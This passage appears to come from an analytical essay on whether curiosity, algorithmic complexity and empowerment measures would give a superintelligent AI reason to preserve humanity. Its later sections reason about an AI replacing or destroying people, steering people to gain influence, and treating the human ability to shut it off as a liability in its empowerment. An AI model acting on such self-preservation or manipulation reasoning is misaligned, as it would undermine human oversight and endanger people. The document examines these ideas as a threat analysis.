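Experiments show that some human learners behave roughly like this. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants, aged seven and eight months, cartoon boxes that opened repeatedly and sometimes had a toy inside. They used a statistical model to compute the plain surprise of each event, given what the infant had already seen. The infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising, and least likely when its surprise was about 1.25 bits, equivalent to a 42% chance of the event happening.

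The effect was small in that experiment (p = 0.049) and much larger in another, in which 30 infants watched three boxes. But Kidd and her colleagues measured surprise rather than improvement, so their result fits a learner that just likes moderate difficulty as well as it fits one that seeks progress.

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) measured success and improvement separately. In the experiment, 382 adults saw four families of cartoon monsters and guessed which of two foods each monster liked. Three families followed rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the preferences were random, so nobody could learn them. After 15 compulsory guesses on each family, participants made 250 more on families of their choice. The researchers then modelled each person's choices using the share of correct guesses over the last 15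 attempts at a family and the learning progress within those attempts. Learning progress was the change in the share of correct guesses between the earlier and later parts of the 15 attempts.

The model with both quantities fit more than 70% of participants better than the models with only one. Participants who mainly followed progress did better than those who went for whatever they were getting wrong: 64% of the first group mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the second. Nobody assigned people to these styles, so part of the gap may reflect ability. The weight on progress was only slightly positive on average and varied widely between people, with many hardly following progress at all. Participants told to learn as much as possible spent 37% of their time on the random monsters, so an AI told to be as curious as it can might also spend much of its time on things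 it can't learn.

In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and Mars let people move freely between environments. Participants tended to stay in an environment while they were making progress, and they chose the next one based partly on how much progress they expected and partly on how new it looked. Researchers have not yet agreed on a single formula for learning progress, according to the review *The Curious U*.

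None of this shows that an AI would find the same things rewarding. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that humans and current AI systems learn in very different ways and start from different knowledge, so what leads to learning progress for one may not for the other. A system trained on most of what people have written may have already made the easy progress in understanding humanity before it begins to study it.

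### Can past progress predict the next breakthrough?

Herrmann and Schmidhuber define interestingness as *expected future* compression progress, because a learner has to choose before it knows what it will gain. They ask whether past progress can predict future progress.

The measure assumes an observer that has compressed its whole past into a string B, meets an object o, and tries to compress the two together. If o is noise, it adds bits and reveals no pattern. If o has patterns unrelated to B, they shorten only its own description. In the most interesting case, o and B each help compress the other, as the weather records helped compress the woman's answers.

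Call the combined string x. Let K^r(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within r steps. When r is small, the shortest program just stores x in full. More steps allow shorter programs that compute x instead of storing it. The *complexity–runtime profile* of x is the graph of K^r(x) against r. It never rises, and each sudden drop is a breakthrough that becomes possible with that much computation. The observer has seen the graph up to some point and wants to know whether there are more drops to come.

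To calculate the odds, Herrmann and Schmidhuber use a related graph that divides a description of x into two parts. One part is a model, which holds the structure, and the other picks x out from all the strings that fit the model. Suppose the last breakthrough came with a model of m bits and brought the total description down to k bits, and the observer has since tried models of up to t bits without success. They call t − m the *stagnation length*.

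The argument then comes down to counting. If no breakthrough remains, the k − m bits outside the model are pure noise and can take any values, so about 2^(k−m) strings fit what the observer has seen. If a further breakthrough lies at t bits or beyond, more of the description is structure and less is free to vary, which leaves only about 2^(k−t) strings. When all strings of the same length are equally likely, the chance of another breakthrough is roughly

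2^(k−t) / 2^(k−m) = 2^−(t−m).

With k = 1,000, m = 100 and t = 120, the probability is about one in a million. The result holds only up to a factor that grows as some power of the string's length, so it is informative only when the stagnation is long compared with the logarithm of that length. Beyond that point, each extra bit of stagnation halves the probability. The number and size of earlier breakthroughs make almost no difference. Many practical curiosity systems, by contrast, depend mainly on the size of recent progress.

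The calculation depends on the observer's prior, which here covers the strings that the world might contain. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three.

| Prior | How the world produces strings | Chance of another breakthrough | Expected saving if one comes (k = 1,000, t = 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A monkey types the string itself | Halves with each bit of stagnation | About 2 bits |
| Algorithmic | A monkey types a program, which prints the string | Also halves, but starts about 880 times higher in this example | About 440 bits |
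| Speed | As above, but long running times count against a program | Practically zero | About 440 bits |

Expected future progress is the chance of a saving multiplied by its size. In this example, given the same evidence, an observer with the algorithmic prior expects nearly 200,000 times as much progress as one with the length prior. Its expectations still shrink at the same exponential rate.

Stagnation here is a number of bits, not a number of years. To convert it into running time one needs the busy beaver function, the longest time for which any program of a given length can run before it stops. That function grows faster than anything a computer can calculate, so most of the running times in the theory are physically impossible. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore also ran real programs on three very simple systems that can in principle compute anything:

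- 2-Tag, which rewrites strings of letters by fixed rules (about 120 million programs).
- Rule 110, a row of black and white cells that update according to their neighbours (about 34 million).
- Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language (about 2.3 billion).

They stopped each program after 100,000 steps if it hadn't finished. In all three systems, the longer an output had gone without progress, the less progress remained on average, this time measured in ordinary steps. The speed prior gave less pessimistic results than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where programs must run for a long time before they do anything complicated. None of the programs was longer than 25 symbols, and their output is nothing like a person.

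Herrmann and Schmidhuber don't discuss whether an AI would stay interested in people, so applying their result to people is an inference. If it carried over, an AI that had gone a long time without a breakthrough about humans should expect few more, almost regardless of how many it had made before. But the theory assumes an observer that compresses about as well as possible and a string that is fixed, whereas people keep producing new data. It also leaves out what the string is about, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that knowing the kind of object amounts to having a different prior.

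People probably deserve a more favourable prior than a monkey's typing. In their conclusion, Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that biological systems and the weather offer an "almost endless well of regularities", with each discovery revealing new puzzles. For such objects, they would expect a long history of progress to be a better guide to future progress than the date of the most recent progress. This is a conjecture, and they haven't yet worked out which prior would produce it. The same passage lists the Mandelbrot set and Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid of cells, as artificial objects of the same kind, and an AI could keep either of them without keeping any people.

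### When the observer moves on

A subject stops being interesting to Schmidhuber's curious machine once it is exhausted, or sooner if other data would take less computation to compress. How soon depends on the shape of the learning curve.

If the observer's error on people falls the way its error on the woman's rate did, the error after n units of study is n^(−1/2). Progress per unit is then the rate at which the error falls, ½ n^(−3/2).

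| Units of study | Error left | Progress per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.177 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.0005 |

A fresh topic that starts with only a tenth of the yield that people gave at first, or 0.05 per unit, becomes the better choice once n^(−3/2) drops below a tenth, at n = 10^(2/3), or 4.6. The observer therefore leaves people after about five units of study, with nearly half of its original error remaining. A learner that follows information gain, which falls roughly as 1/n, would switch after ten units.

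The timing of the switch depends much more on the size of a unit than on the exact curve. If the error falls as n^(−a) for any positive a, the switch comes after 10^(1/(1+a)) units, which is always less than ten. But if one unit takes a thousand years of observation, five units take five thousand years.

The observer may also come back to people, because the new topic gets stale too. With only one alternative, whose curve has the same shape, the observer ends up spending about 82% of its time on people. With a hundred such alternatives, it spends about 4%, and if fresh topics never run out, it never returns. The result therefore depends on how much else there is to learn, and a universe that a superintelligence finds worth understanding presumably contains more than a hundred topics.

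### People who change

Humanity keeps changing, but the argument so far treats it as fixed. People change religion, emigrate, invent things and overthrow governments, and each time the observer's predictions go wrong, so it has room to improve again. This is the best argument that people would stay interesting, and it fits Musk's 2026 argument. Whether it succeeds depends on how people change and how fast.

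Slow, steady change doesn't keep a person interesting to this kind of learner. If a woman's habits drift a little every week, the observer's error settles at the level where new learning only offsets what has gone out of date. Even if she changes greatly over twenty years, the error stays flat, so learning progress is zero. Progress resumes only if her habits change in bursts, with stable periods long enough for the observer to learn each new pattern.

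The formula itself poses a problem for bursts, because the progress lost in each upheaval cancels the progress gained in the recovery. Progress is positive when the error falls and negative when it rises, so the total over a long period is the first error minus the last. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, propose counting the size of a change in performance and ignoring its direction. This would make upheavals rewarding, but it would also reward noise. If an observer compares two separate averages of 25 coin-toss guesses, they will differ by about 0.11 on average through luck alone. With absolute values, the observer would keep being rewarded for such differences unless it averaged over much longer stretches.

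Suppose instead that the observer counts only falls in error. Let one unit be the amount of study over which the observer averages, and suppose people change so much every T units that the error returns to 1. Between changes the error falls from 1 to T^(−1/2), so the average progress per unit is (1 − T^(−1/2))/T.

| Units between changes | Average progress per unit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.146 |
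| 3 | 0.141 |
| 5 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.068 |
| 15 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.009 |

When people change every unit of time or faster, the observer's error stays near its initial level, and they look like noise to it. If the alternative is still worth 0.05 per unit, watching people continuously is better than leaving them for good when they change every two to fourteen units. When changes are rarer than that, the observer does better to visit for about five units after each change and spend the rest of its time elsewhere.

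Whether human history falls within that range depends on how fast the observer learns. If a way of life lasts 25 years, an observer whose unit of time is a decade would watch continuously. One whose unit is a year would watch for about five years in every 25, and one whose unit is a day would watch for five days in every 25 years. Human life would seem to change more slowly to a faster learner, and a superintelligence would presumably learn fast. It might also be tempted to cause upheavals to speed up the change.

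Humanity has one advantage over a single person: people don't all change at once. If about 1,800 groups changed independently and at different times, even the observer that needs only five days per change would always have a new one to study. This assumes that each change restarts the learning curve completely, which real changes don't do. People who adopt a new religion or technology still eat, sleep, envy and fall in love, all of which the observer has already learned about. If a change brings back only a tenth of the original error, every figure in the table shrinks to a tenth of its value, and the highest becomes about 0.015, well below the 0.05 available elsewhere.

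### The six candidates by progress

The table leaves out costs and assumes an observer that counts only falls in error.

| Candidate | Learning progress | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered rival | Highest, if its maker fits the pace of new material to the observer | Highest, if new patterns stay within the observer's reach |
| Simulation | Like the person's, or higher if the observer can set its speed | The same |
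| Living person | High at first, then in bursts after real changes | High at first, then from new behaviour and old data |
| Recording | Zero once the observer has learned it | Continues while undiscovered patterns remain |
| Rock | Near zero | Small and soon over |
| Noise source | Zero once the observer knows its statistics | The same |

A living person still ranks well above the rock and the static. She does worse than before against the engineered rival, because its maker can introduce a new set of rules every two or three units, the interval with the highest yield, while her life changes at a pace unrelated to the observer's needs. A faithful simulation of her has the same habits but can run faster, so an observer that finds 25 years too long to wait for the next generation could simulate those years in an afternoon.

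## Are people complex in the sense that algorithmic complexity measures?

Learning progress fades as the learner comes to understand people, but a score that depends only on the object stays the same however well an AI knows it. Kolmogorov complexity, the best-known score of this kind, serves Musk's purpose poorly because radio static scores higher than people. Researchers have tried to correct this in several ways, and people do better on some of the corrected measures.

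### The length of the shortest program

For a universal computer U, the shortest-program length, or *Kolmogorov complexity*, of a string x is

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

Here |p| is the length of the program p in bits, and U(p) is what U prints when it runs p. A universal computer can run any program, if necessary by imitating another computer.

The choice of U changes K(x) by at most the length of a translator that lets one machine run another's programs, and that length is the same for every x. Charles Bennett, then a researcher at IBM, put it at a few thousand bits for simple machines in his talk *Complexity in the Universe*. In the discussion afterwards, a colleague asked about an operating system that prints the human genome when someone presses "H". Bennett answered that such a computer isn't simple, and that even there the scores would shift by no more than the information content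 of the genome. That is a large shift for a person's score. An AI trained on most of what people have written is a little like the computer with the H key, since it can describe people in few bits.

No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a program of a few thousand bits could use it to find and print a string with a complexity above a million bits, but by definition no program that short can print such a string. Gregory Chaitin proved a related result, that every fixed set of axioms has a limit above which it cannot prove the complexity of any particular string to be. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on typical machines this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. With a limit that low, no proof from the axioms could show that a particular woman's genome needs a longer program, although nobody doubts that it does.

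The measure is still useful. Scott Aaronson argues in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* that the definition turns vague intuitions into theorems, for example that the overwhelming majority of strings have no pattern. The proof is that there are far fewer short programs than strings, so the fraction of strings that a program can shorten by c bits or more is below 2^−c. For example, fewer than one in a million sequences of coin tosses can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

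Random noise therefore scores about as high as anything of its length can. A record of a person's life scores lower than noise of the same length, because the person's habits make the record easier to compress. Scott Alexander wrote in his Astral Codex Ten essay that an AI whose curiosity followed such a definition might behave well in training and later want to replace humans with random noise.

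### How many bits a person takes

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each takes 2 bits because there are four possible letters. That makes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes, slightly more than fits on a compact disc.

Estimates for the brain often start with *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), in which Thomas Bartol and colleagues measured synapses, the connections between nerve cells, in a small piece of a rat's hippocampus. They could tell about 26 sizes apart, which gives log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, per synapse. A human brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. If each stores as much as a rat's, their strengths come to 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 59 terabytes. Listing which of some 86 billion cells each synapse leads to would take at most another 36 bits per synapse, or about 450 terabytes in all.

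Two 30-terabyte hard disks full of random bits have as much algorithmic complexity as the strengths of a person's synapses, and a computer could fill both in under two days. Fewer than twenty such disks would match the synaptic strengths and the brain's wiring combined.

Describing a woman atom by atom would take far more than 500 terabytes, but it still wouldn't rank her highest. Bennett points out that for states of matter, Kolmogorov complexity is close to ordinary entropy, so the same atoms would have an even higher complexity as a cloud of hot gas.

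His remarks on the genome raise another problem for Musk. Where several spellings of a gene would work equally well, evolution happened on one of them, and these "frozen accidents" take up bits. The parts needed for survival could in principle be worked out, so they take up fewer. On this account, a person's score reflects what was left to chance in her and is a poor measure of how well organised she is.

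### One person, given another

*Conditional complexity*, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x given y. It is small when x and y are two people's genomes. The 1000 Genomes Project, in *A global reference for human genetic variation* (2015), found that a typical person differs from the reference genome at between 4.1 and 5 million sites. Recording each difference takes about 13 bits, most of them for its location, so 5 million differences take 65 million bits. This is about 8 megabytes, or 1% of the genome's size. In *Human genomes as email attachments* (2009), Scott Christley and colleagues compressed the genome of James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, to 4 megabytes.

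If the parents' genomes are already on file, describing a child's genome takes less than 600 bytes. The description lists about 70 places where the parents' chromosomes crossed over and about 70 new mutations, at just over 30 bits each. An exact copy of anyone adds almost nothing, because the program only has to print the same string twice.

Brains probably differ much more. At Bennett's talk, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann commented that development adds a large amount of partly random information, so a human being is far more individual than her DNA. Nobody knows how much a description of one person's brain would shorten the 59-terabyte description of another's. But people who share a species, a language and a culture are partly redundant on this measure, whereas adding a second disk of fresh noise to the first doubles the score.

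### A person's state and her future

All these figures describe a person at one moment. Musk's 2026 argument is about what she and everyone else will do next, and Kolmogorov complexity gives a strange result when applied to that future behavior.

In a sealed world that runs by fixed laws without chance, a program that contains the world's present state and its laws can print its state at any later time, if it is given that time. Specifying one second in the next thousand years takes 35 bits. Even if a civilisation rose and fell in those years, the world's future would add only 35 bits to its present on this measure.

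A record of a woman's next ten years can contain many bits that aren't in her today. They come from her surroundings, including news, weather and other people's remarks, or from chance, if the world contains genuine chance. Her own thinking adds no new bits, as far as it follows from her present state and what reaches her.

Finzi and colleagues object to this feature of the theory. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that started from the rules of chess, played against itself and reached superhuman strength. The rules and the learning method are short, so by Kolmogorov's measure everything AlphaZero learned about openings and tactics adds little or no information. An AI that judged information this way would see no point in watching humanity develop.

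### Separating structure from noise

One way to stop noise from winning is to split the shortest description of an object into a part for its structure and a part for its accidents, and to count only the first. This is *sophistication*, an idea of Kolmogorov's that Moshe Koppel developed in the 1980s. The structure is a set S of strings that includes x, and the accidents pick x out from the set:

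soph(x) = the smallest K(S) for which K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c.

|S| is the number of strings in the set and c is a small allowance. The earlier example of a woman who walked to work on 900 days out of 1,000 shows the idea. If nothing else about her answers has a pattern, the set "all lists with 900 yeses" takes about 10 bits to state, and picking out her actual list takes about 465 more. Her sophistication is 10 bits or so. A list of coin tosses scores near zero, because its set is simply all lists.

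But almost everything else scores near zero too. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) explains why. For any short program that uses chance, let S be the set of all outputs about as probable as the one it produced. Describing S takes only the program and a number whose length grows as the logarithm of the output's size. The output is almost certainly a typical member of S, so its sophistication is low.

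If the universe began in a simple state and runs on simple laws plus chance, the same reasoning applies to everything in it. The person, her recording, her simulation, the rock and the noise source would then all have close to zero sophistication. An object engineered to score higher would hardly do better, because the only known way to produce a highly sophisticated string is a mathematical construction that would take far too long to run.

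*Effective complexity*, which Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed in 1996, is the length of a compressed description of an object's regularities. It resembles sophistication, except that someone can choose which regularities matter. At Bennett's talk, Gell-Mann said that for short messages the figures have no absolute meaning until one fixes the language and the level of detail. A list of regularities that covers grammar, memory and family life would put the living person and a faithful simulation first, with a long enough recording close behind. A geologist's list might put the rock first, and a rival object could be engineered to fit either list. Noise would not come first under any of these lists. So people can come first by effective complexity, but only after someone has chosen a list that suits them, which is the kind of choice Musk hoped to avoid.

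### Cream in coffee

Aaronson and colleagues wanted a version they could compute, so they simulated a cup of coffee. Their grid starts with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half, and at each step the program swaps one pair of neighbouring particles of different kinds. To measure structure, they blurred the picture by averaging each cell with its neighbours, sorted the averages into mostly coffee, mostly cream and mixed, and compressed the result with an ordinary file compressor. They used the compressed size of the unblurred picture to estimate entropy.

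Entropy kept rising until the cup was fully mixed. The complexity of the blurred picture rose while the cream spread unevenly, then fell as the mixture became uniform. Its peak was proportional to the grid's width, and the time to reach it was proportional to the number of particles, so doubling the width about doubles the peak and quadruples the time.

In a second version, cream particles moved independently and could share a cell. Its measured complexity also rose and fell, but this was an artefact of random flickering in cells on the border between two categories. With seven categories and a correction for border cells, the curve flattened in this version and kept its shape in the first. Aaronson and colleagues also proved that the blurred picture always has a short description when the particles don't interact. For the interacting version they have only the simulation, which isn't a proof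 because file compressors give upper limits on complexity and a proof would need a lower limit.

They see the same pattern in the universe, which was smooth just after the Big Bang and will be smooth again when the last black holes have evaporated. Stars, planets and people exist in the time between. This measure fits Musk's intuition better than Kolmogorov complexity does, since the dead rock and the static both score low. But the result depends on the blur. An AI that averaged over squares a kilometre wide would detect cities but not the people in them. Aaronson and colleagues defend their choice of blur by arguing that observers see large features more easily than small ones, but they concede that it rests on human intuition and perception.

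### What a limited observer can extract

Finzi and colleagues trace the trouble with the older measures to an imaginary observer with unlimited computing power. A computer can stretch a short secret key into a billion bits that, as far as anyone knows, no practical test can tell from coin tosses. Their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, yet anyone without the key sees only noise. *Epiplexity* is a measure of structure for an observer with a limited budget. It allows only programs that finish within T steps. Each program P is a model that gives a probability to every possible dataset, and the best model, P*, is the one that minimises

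|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

its own length plus the average number of bits it fails to predict. Epiplexity is the length of P*. The unpredicted remainder is the *time-bounded entropy*.

A thousand coin tosses need almost no model and leave 1,000 unpredicted bits. For the woman who walks to work unless it rains, a model of about 30 bits predicts every answer from the weather records. Epiplexity is the size of the model, so hers is about 30 bits, given the weather. The observer's compression progress would be the 970 bits that the model saves.

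Finzi and colleagues roughly estimate epiplexity by training a neural network on the data and measuring the area between the curve of its prediction error during training and the error's final level. They tested this on three relatives of Rule 110, which each update a row of 64 black and white cells, by training a network to predict the row after 48 steps. The network learned Rule 15's pattern quickly and had little to store. It made no progress on Rule 30, whose output looked like pure noise. Epiplexity was high for Rule 54, where the network kept improving slowly because the cells form moving shapes that collide in partly predictable ways.

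Among natural datasets given the same computing budget, a collection of web pages had the highest epiplexity, followed by records of chess games. Small photographs came last, with over 99% of their information random. Language also ranked first and images last in an estimate for a trillion tokens (the units in which models read data) and a computing budget similar to that of a large language model. These results are the best empirical support in the literature for the idea that humans produce unusually rich structure.

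The web pages are recordings, though, and the network learns the same from them whether or not their authors are alive. The score is also easy to manipulate. When Finzi and colleagues printed each chess game's final position before its moves, the epiplexity rose because the network had to infer how the position came about. It also rose in another test, when they hid part of the input that determined the data. An engineer could use both methods on any dataset.

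More computing power usually raises epiplexity, because it lets an observer find more patterns. But epiplexity falls once the observer can simulate the process directly. In the experiment on rule 54, when the compute budget was large enough, a network that worked through the intermediate steps became the best model, and epiplexity dropped sharply. An AI that could simulate human history from the laws of physics would likewise not need psychology. Finzi and colleagues think that simulating natural data this way probably takes more computation than any possible observer could perform. If so, even a superintelligence would still find structure in people, but it would also find structure in forests and weather.

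### Evidence of a long history

Bennett took a different route and measured *logical depth*, the running time of a near-shortest program. To make this exact, he imagines monkeys that type random programs into a universal computer. P(x) is the probability that a monkey's program prints x, and Pₜ(x) is the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is *t-deep with b bits of confidence* if

Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2^−b.

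With b = 20, programs that finish within t steps contribute less than a millionth of the probability of producing x. Anyone who claims that x arose that quickly must therefore accept a less than one-in-a-million coincidence.

A row of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program just contains the string and prints it. The second million digits of π may be deep, since they look random but come from a short program that has to calculate for a while. Even an old rock is shallow if a computer can quickly simulate its uneventful history.

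Bennett had people in mind from the start. The abstract of his 1988 paper on the subject, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), lists the human body and the digits of π among objects that contain evidence of a nontrivial history. But he wanted to measure structure regardless of what it can do, so he also counted a dead body, a book and a fossil as complex. He said in a talk that a colony of bacteria is probably still deep immediately after it dies and becomes shallow as it decays. In the same talk, he said that a pull-tab from a beer can probably made the ground where he found it nearly as deep as the civilisation that produced the beer. He said the Alhambra is deeper than the tab, "but maybe not much."

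Copies also add little depth. In a later essay, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett notes that a flask full of bacteria is hardly deeper than the single cell that seeded it, and that one DNA molecule contains evidence of the whole evolutionary process. Adding padding or a good deal of noise doesn't remove depth either.

The table compares the candidates on the measures that don't need a chosen list of regularities. It assumes records of about the same length.

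| Candidate | Kolmogorov complexity | Sophistication | Epiplexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living person | Below noise | Near zero | High | High |
| Recording | Same as the events it records | Near zero | Same as watching the person | Nearly the person's |
| Simulation | About the person's | Near zero | About the person's | About the person's |
| Engineered rival | As high as noise | Near zero in practice | As high as its maker can arrange | As high as its maker's computing time allows |
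| Noise source | Highest | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |
| Rock | High atom by atom, low in outline | Near zero | Low | Near zero |

### Could an AI make something as deep as humanity?

Musk's best argument from complexity relies on depth, because depth can't be produced quickly. Under Bennett's *slow growth law*, a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. To see why, suppose a short, fast procedure turned a shallow string x into y. Running the quick program for x and then the procedure would be a short, fast way to make y, so y would not be deep. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) contains a more direct proof than earlier ones.

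In *Organized Complexity* (2016), Jean-Paul Delahaye and Clément Vidal apply the law to biological, cultural and technological evolution, arguing that none of these can create new structures quickly. In *Universal Ethics* they propose that things with a long computational history have value in themselves, which would be a reason to preserve living beings, books and works of art. An AI with this value couldn't expect to break humanity down into atoms and quickly make something equally deep from them. It also wouldn't lose interest in people once it understood them. But the argument covers all life. A beetle has as many years of evolution behind it as a person does, and only culture gives the person additional depth.

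Bennett's method gives an upper limit on depth. If a computer can simulate a process in t steps, the process is unlikely to have produced anything much deeper than t. In a 2020 draft report on forecasting transformative AI, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ operations. In *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (2015), Hanna Landenmark, Duncan Forgan and Charles Cockell counted operations on DNA instead, and speculatively estimated that life today performs about 10³⁹ a second. Over four billion years, that rate would give about 10⁵⁶ operations.

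Today's AI chips manage very roughly 10¹² operations per joule. They would need about three billion years to perform 10⁴¹ operations on a terawatt, which is over a quarter of the world's electricity, but only about four minutes on the Sun's whole output. Performing 10⁵⁶ operations would take them roughly ten billion years even on the Sun's whole output. So whether an AI could match evolution's computation elsewhere depends heavily on which estimate is closer to the truth.

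Both estimates could be far too high as measures of depth. Most creatures that ever lived left no trace in anyone alive, and depth includes only the steps that no shortcut avoids. Nobody has proved that people are deep, which would require showing that no equally simple cause could have produced them faster. Bennett also says that the answer depends on whether the reference computer works in parallel. If it does, only successive steps count. If evolution needed one successive step a second, a machine that takes three billion steps a second would get through four billion years of evolution in about 16 months. If evolution needed a million a second, the machine would take over a million years.

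An AI that wanted depth for its own sake wouldn't have to repeat evolution. Bennett argues that, if strong pseudorandom functions exist, some physical processes produce deep objects in a time not wildly greater than the objects' depth. The AI could run a long calculation that has no shortcut and store the result on a hard disk. The disk's contents would look like noise to everyone else, but with enough running time they could become deeper than humanity.

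The slow growth law also limits only how fast anyone can make a deep object from shallow ones, not how fast they can copy an existing one. A laboratory can sequence a genome in about a day, and a camera records a wedding as it happens. An AI that destroyed every trace of life on Earth would struggle to replace the lost depth, but one that first froze a few blood samples and copied the libraries would lose very little of it.

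## Does empowerment give an AI a reason to keep people, and whose empowerment is counted?

Copied libraries and frozen blood samples would preserve nearly all of humanity's logical depth but none of its empowerment, which measures what an agent can do. Living people have plenty of empowerment, and it needn't fall as an observer gets to know them, whereas information gain and learning progress do. Whether empowerment gives an AI a reason to keep people depends on whether the AI counts its own options or theirs.

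### Counting what an agent can bring about

In their 2005 paper *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv argued that sugar around a bacterium, status among chimpanzees and money in a bank account each give their owner more options. They also pointed to the board game Othello, where strategy improved sharply once players noticed the value of having more moves available.

Counting moves isn't quite enough, because two moves can lead to the same result and one move can lead to several. Klyubin and his colleagues therefore treated the world as a communication channel. The agent's next n actions go in at one end, and whatever its sensors show afterwards comes out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the greatest amount of information that the actions could carry into the later observation:

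E = max I(A₁…Aₙ ; S),

where A₁…Aₙ are the actions, S is the observation after the last of them, and the maximum runs over every way of assigning probabilities to the possible sequences of actions. Because of the maximum, an agent gets credit for everything it could do, even if it sits still all day.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a later introduction to the measure, derive a simple rule for worlds without chance. If every sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, the mutual information is just the entropy of the outcomes. This is greatest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely, so

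E = log₂(number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach).

Take a robot on a tiled floor that can step north, south, east or west, or stay put.

| Where the robot starts | Tiles it could be on after five steps | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 61 | 5.93 |
| Dead end of a narrow corridor | 6 | 2.58 |
| Locked cupboard, one tile in size | 1 | 0 |

The robot can attempt the same 3,125 sequences of actions in all three places. In the cupboard they all end the same way.

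An effect adds to an agent's empowerment only if the agent can perceive it. Klyubin and his colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the result, even indirectly, this power adds nothing to your empowerment. They also note that turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right if your sensors include the feeling in your hands, but not if they register only the page number. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this an explicit setting that someone has to choose, a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future the agent cares to control.

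### Why a measure of options appears beside measures of curiosity

Empowerment identifies good places for an agent to be once it knows what its actions do there. It isn't a form of curiosity, and Salge and colleagues say that its designers didn't intend it for exploration. An agent that knows little about its surroundings but has many options can have no incentive to learn more.

Researchers still list empowerment with the curiosity measures because it also gives an agent something to pursue when nobody has set a task, and because it uses the same mathematics. Expected information gain is the mutual information between a hypothesis and an observation, while empowerment is the maximum mutual information between actions and an observation. Empowerment can also lead to exploration as a side effect, since an agent that avoids dead ends tends to move around more. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment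 May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) studies this effect using an approximation, because the exact maximum takes a lot of computation.

The two kinds of measure give different results for anything the agent fully understands. Salge and colleagues begin with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Its owner has nothing left to learn from it, but it keeps its full value as an option. If people were like the corkscrew, an AI could know everything about them and still have a reason to keep them.

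### When the AI counts its own options

Suppose an AI can give an assistant one of two instructions, and it later sees which one she carried out. If she makes mistakes at random at a rate e, the channel from instruction to result has a capacity of

1 − e log₂(1/e) − (1 − e) log₂(1/(1 − e)).

| Who receives the instruction | How often the AI gets what it asked for | Options offered (bits per instruction) |
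|---|---|---|
| A reliable machine | 99.9% | 0.99 |
| A good assistant | 90% | 0.53 |
| A person who decides independently of the instruction | 50% | 0 |
| A person who always does the opposite | 0% | 1 |

The contrarian scores best, because the AI can get the door shut by telling her to open it. The independent woman scores zero, however wise, kind or surprising she may be, because the AI can't bring about anything through her. Musk's 2026 argument values people because nobody knows what they will do next, but under this measure their unpredictability counts against them.

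She could refuse every order and still add to the AI's empowerment if she reacts to something else it does, such as offering her a price, spreading a rumour or complimenting her. The formula rewards influence of any kind, so an AI that maximised it would have a reason to make people easier to steer. As the AI learned how people react, the 90% in the table would rise. It would therefore value people more the better it understood them, but only for the influence it had over them.

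People add most to an AI's empowerment when they can do things it can't. Say the AI can bring about 1,000 distinguishable outcomes by itself, which is about 10 bits. If surgeons, chip factories and courts enable it to bring about another 31,000, it has 32 times as many outcomes and 5 more bits. Institutions matter at least as much as skills. A contract works on a stranger because a court can enforce it, and trade lets the AI get a bridge without knowing how to pour concrete. An AI that destroyed all this before it could replace it would have fewer options, so it has a reason to keep people for a while.

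Empowerment gives an AI less reason to keep people once machines can do the same work. At the rates in the table, 537 machines provide as many bits as 1,000 good assistants. Klyubin and his colleagues give the example of an agent with eyes that lives in total darkness. If the eyes take any resources to maintain, selection for empowerment favours losing them. The same would apply to people who had no effect that the AI could use.

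People can also take options away, most obviously by switching the AI off. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to an agent's death, and they say that maximising empowerment gives an agent a natural aversion to dying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has 20 bits of options with people around and 15 without them. Suppose also that each day there is a 1% chance that people switch it off for good, whatever it does. After a shutdown its actions make no difference, so we multiply the 20 bits by the chance that it is still running.

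| How far ahead the AI looks | Options with people (bits) | Options without people (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 19.8 | 15 |
| 29 days | 14.9 | 15 |
| 100 days | 7.3 | 15 |

For simplicity, the number of options here stays the same as the horizon grows, although in reality it would increase. Looking further ahead makes people more of a liability to an AI that seeks its own empowerment, as long as they hold an off switch. Under information gain, looking further ahead instead gave an AI more reason to leave a woman alive and watch her.

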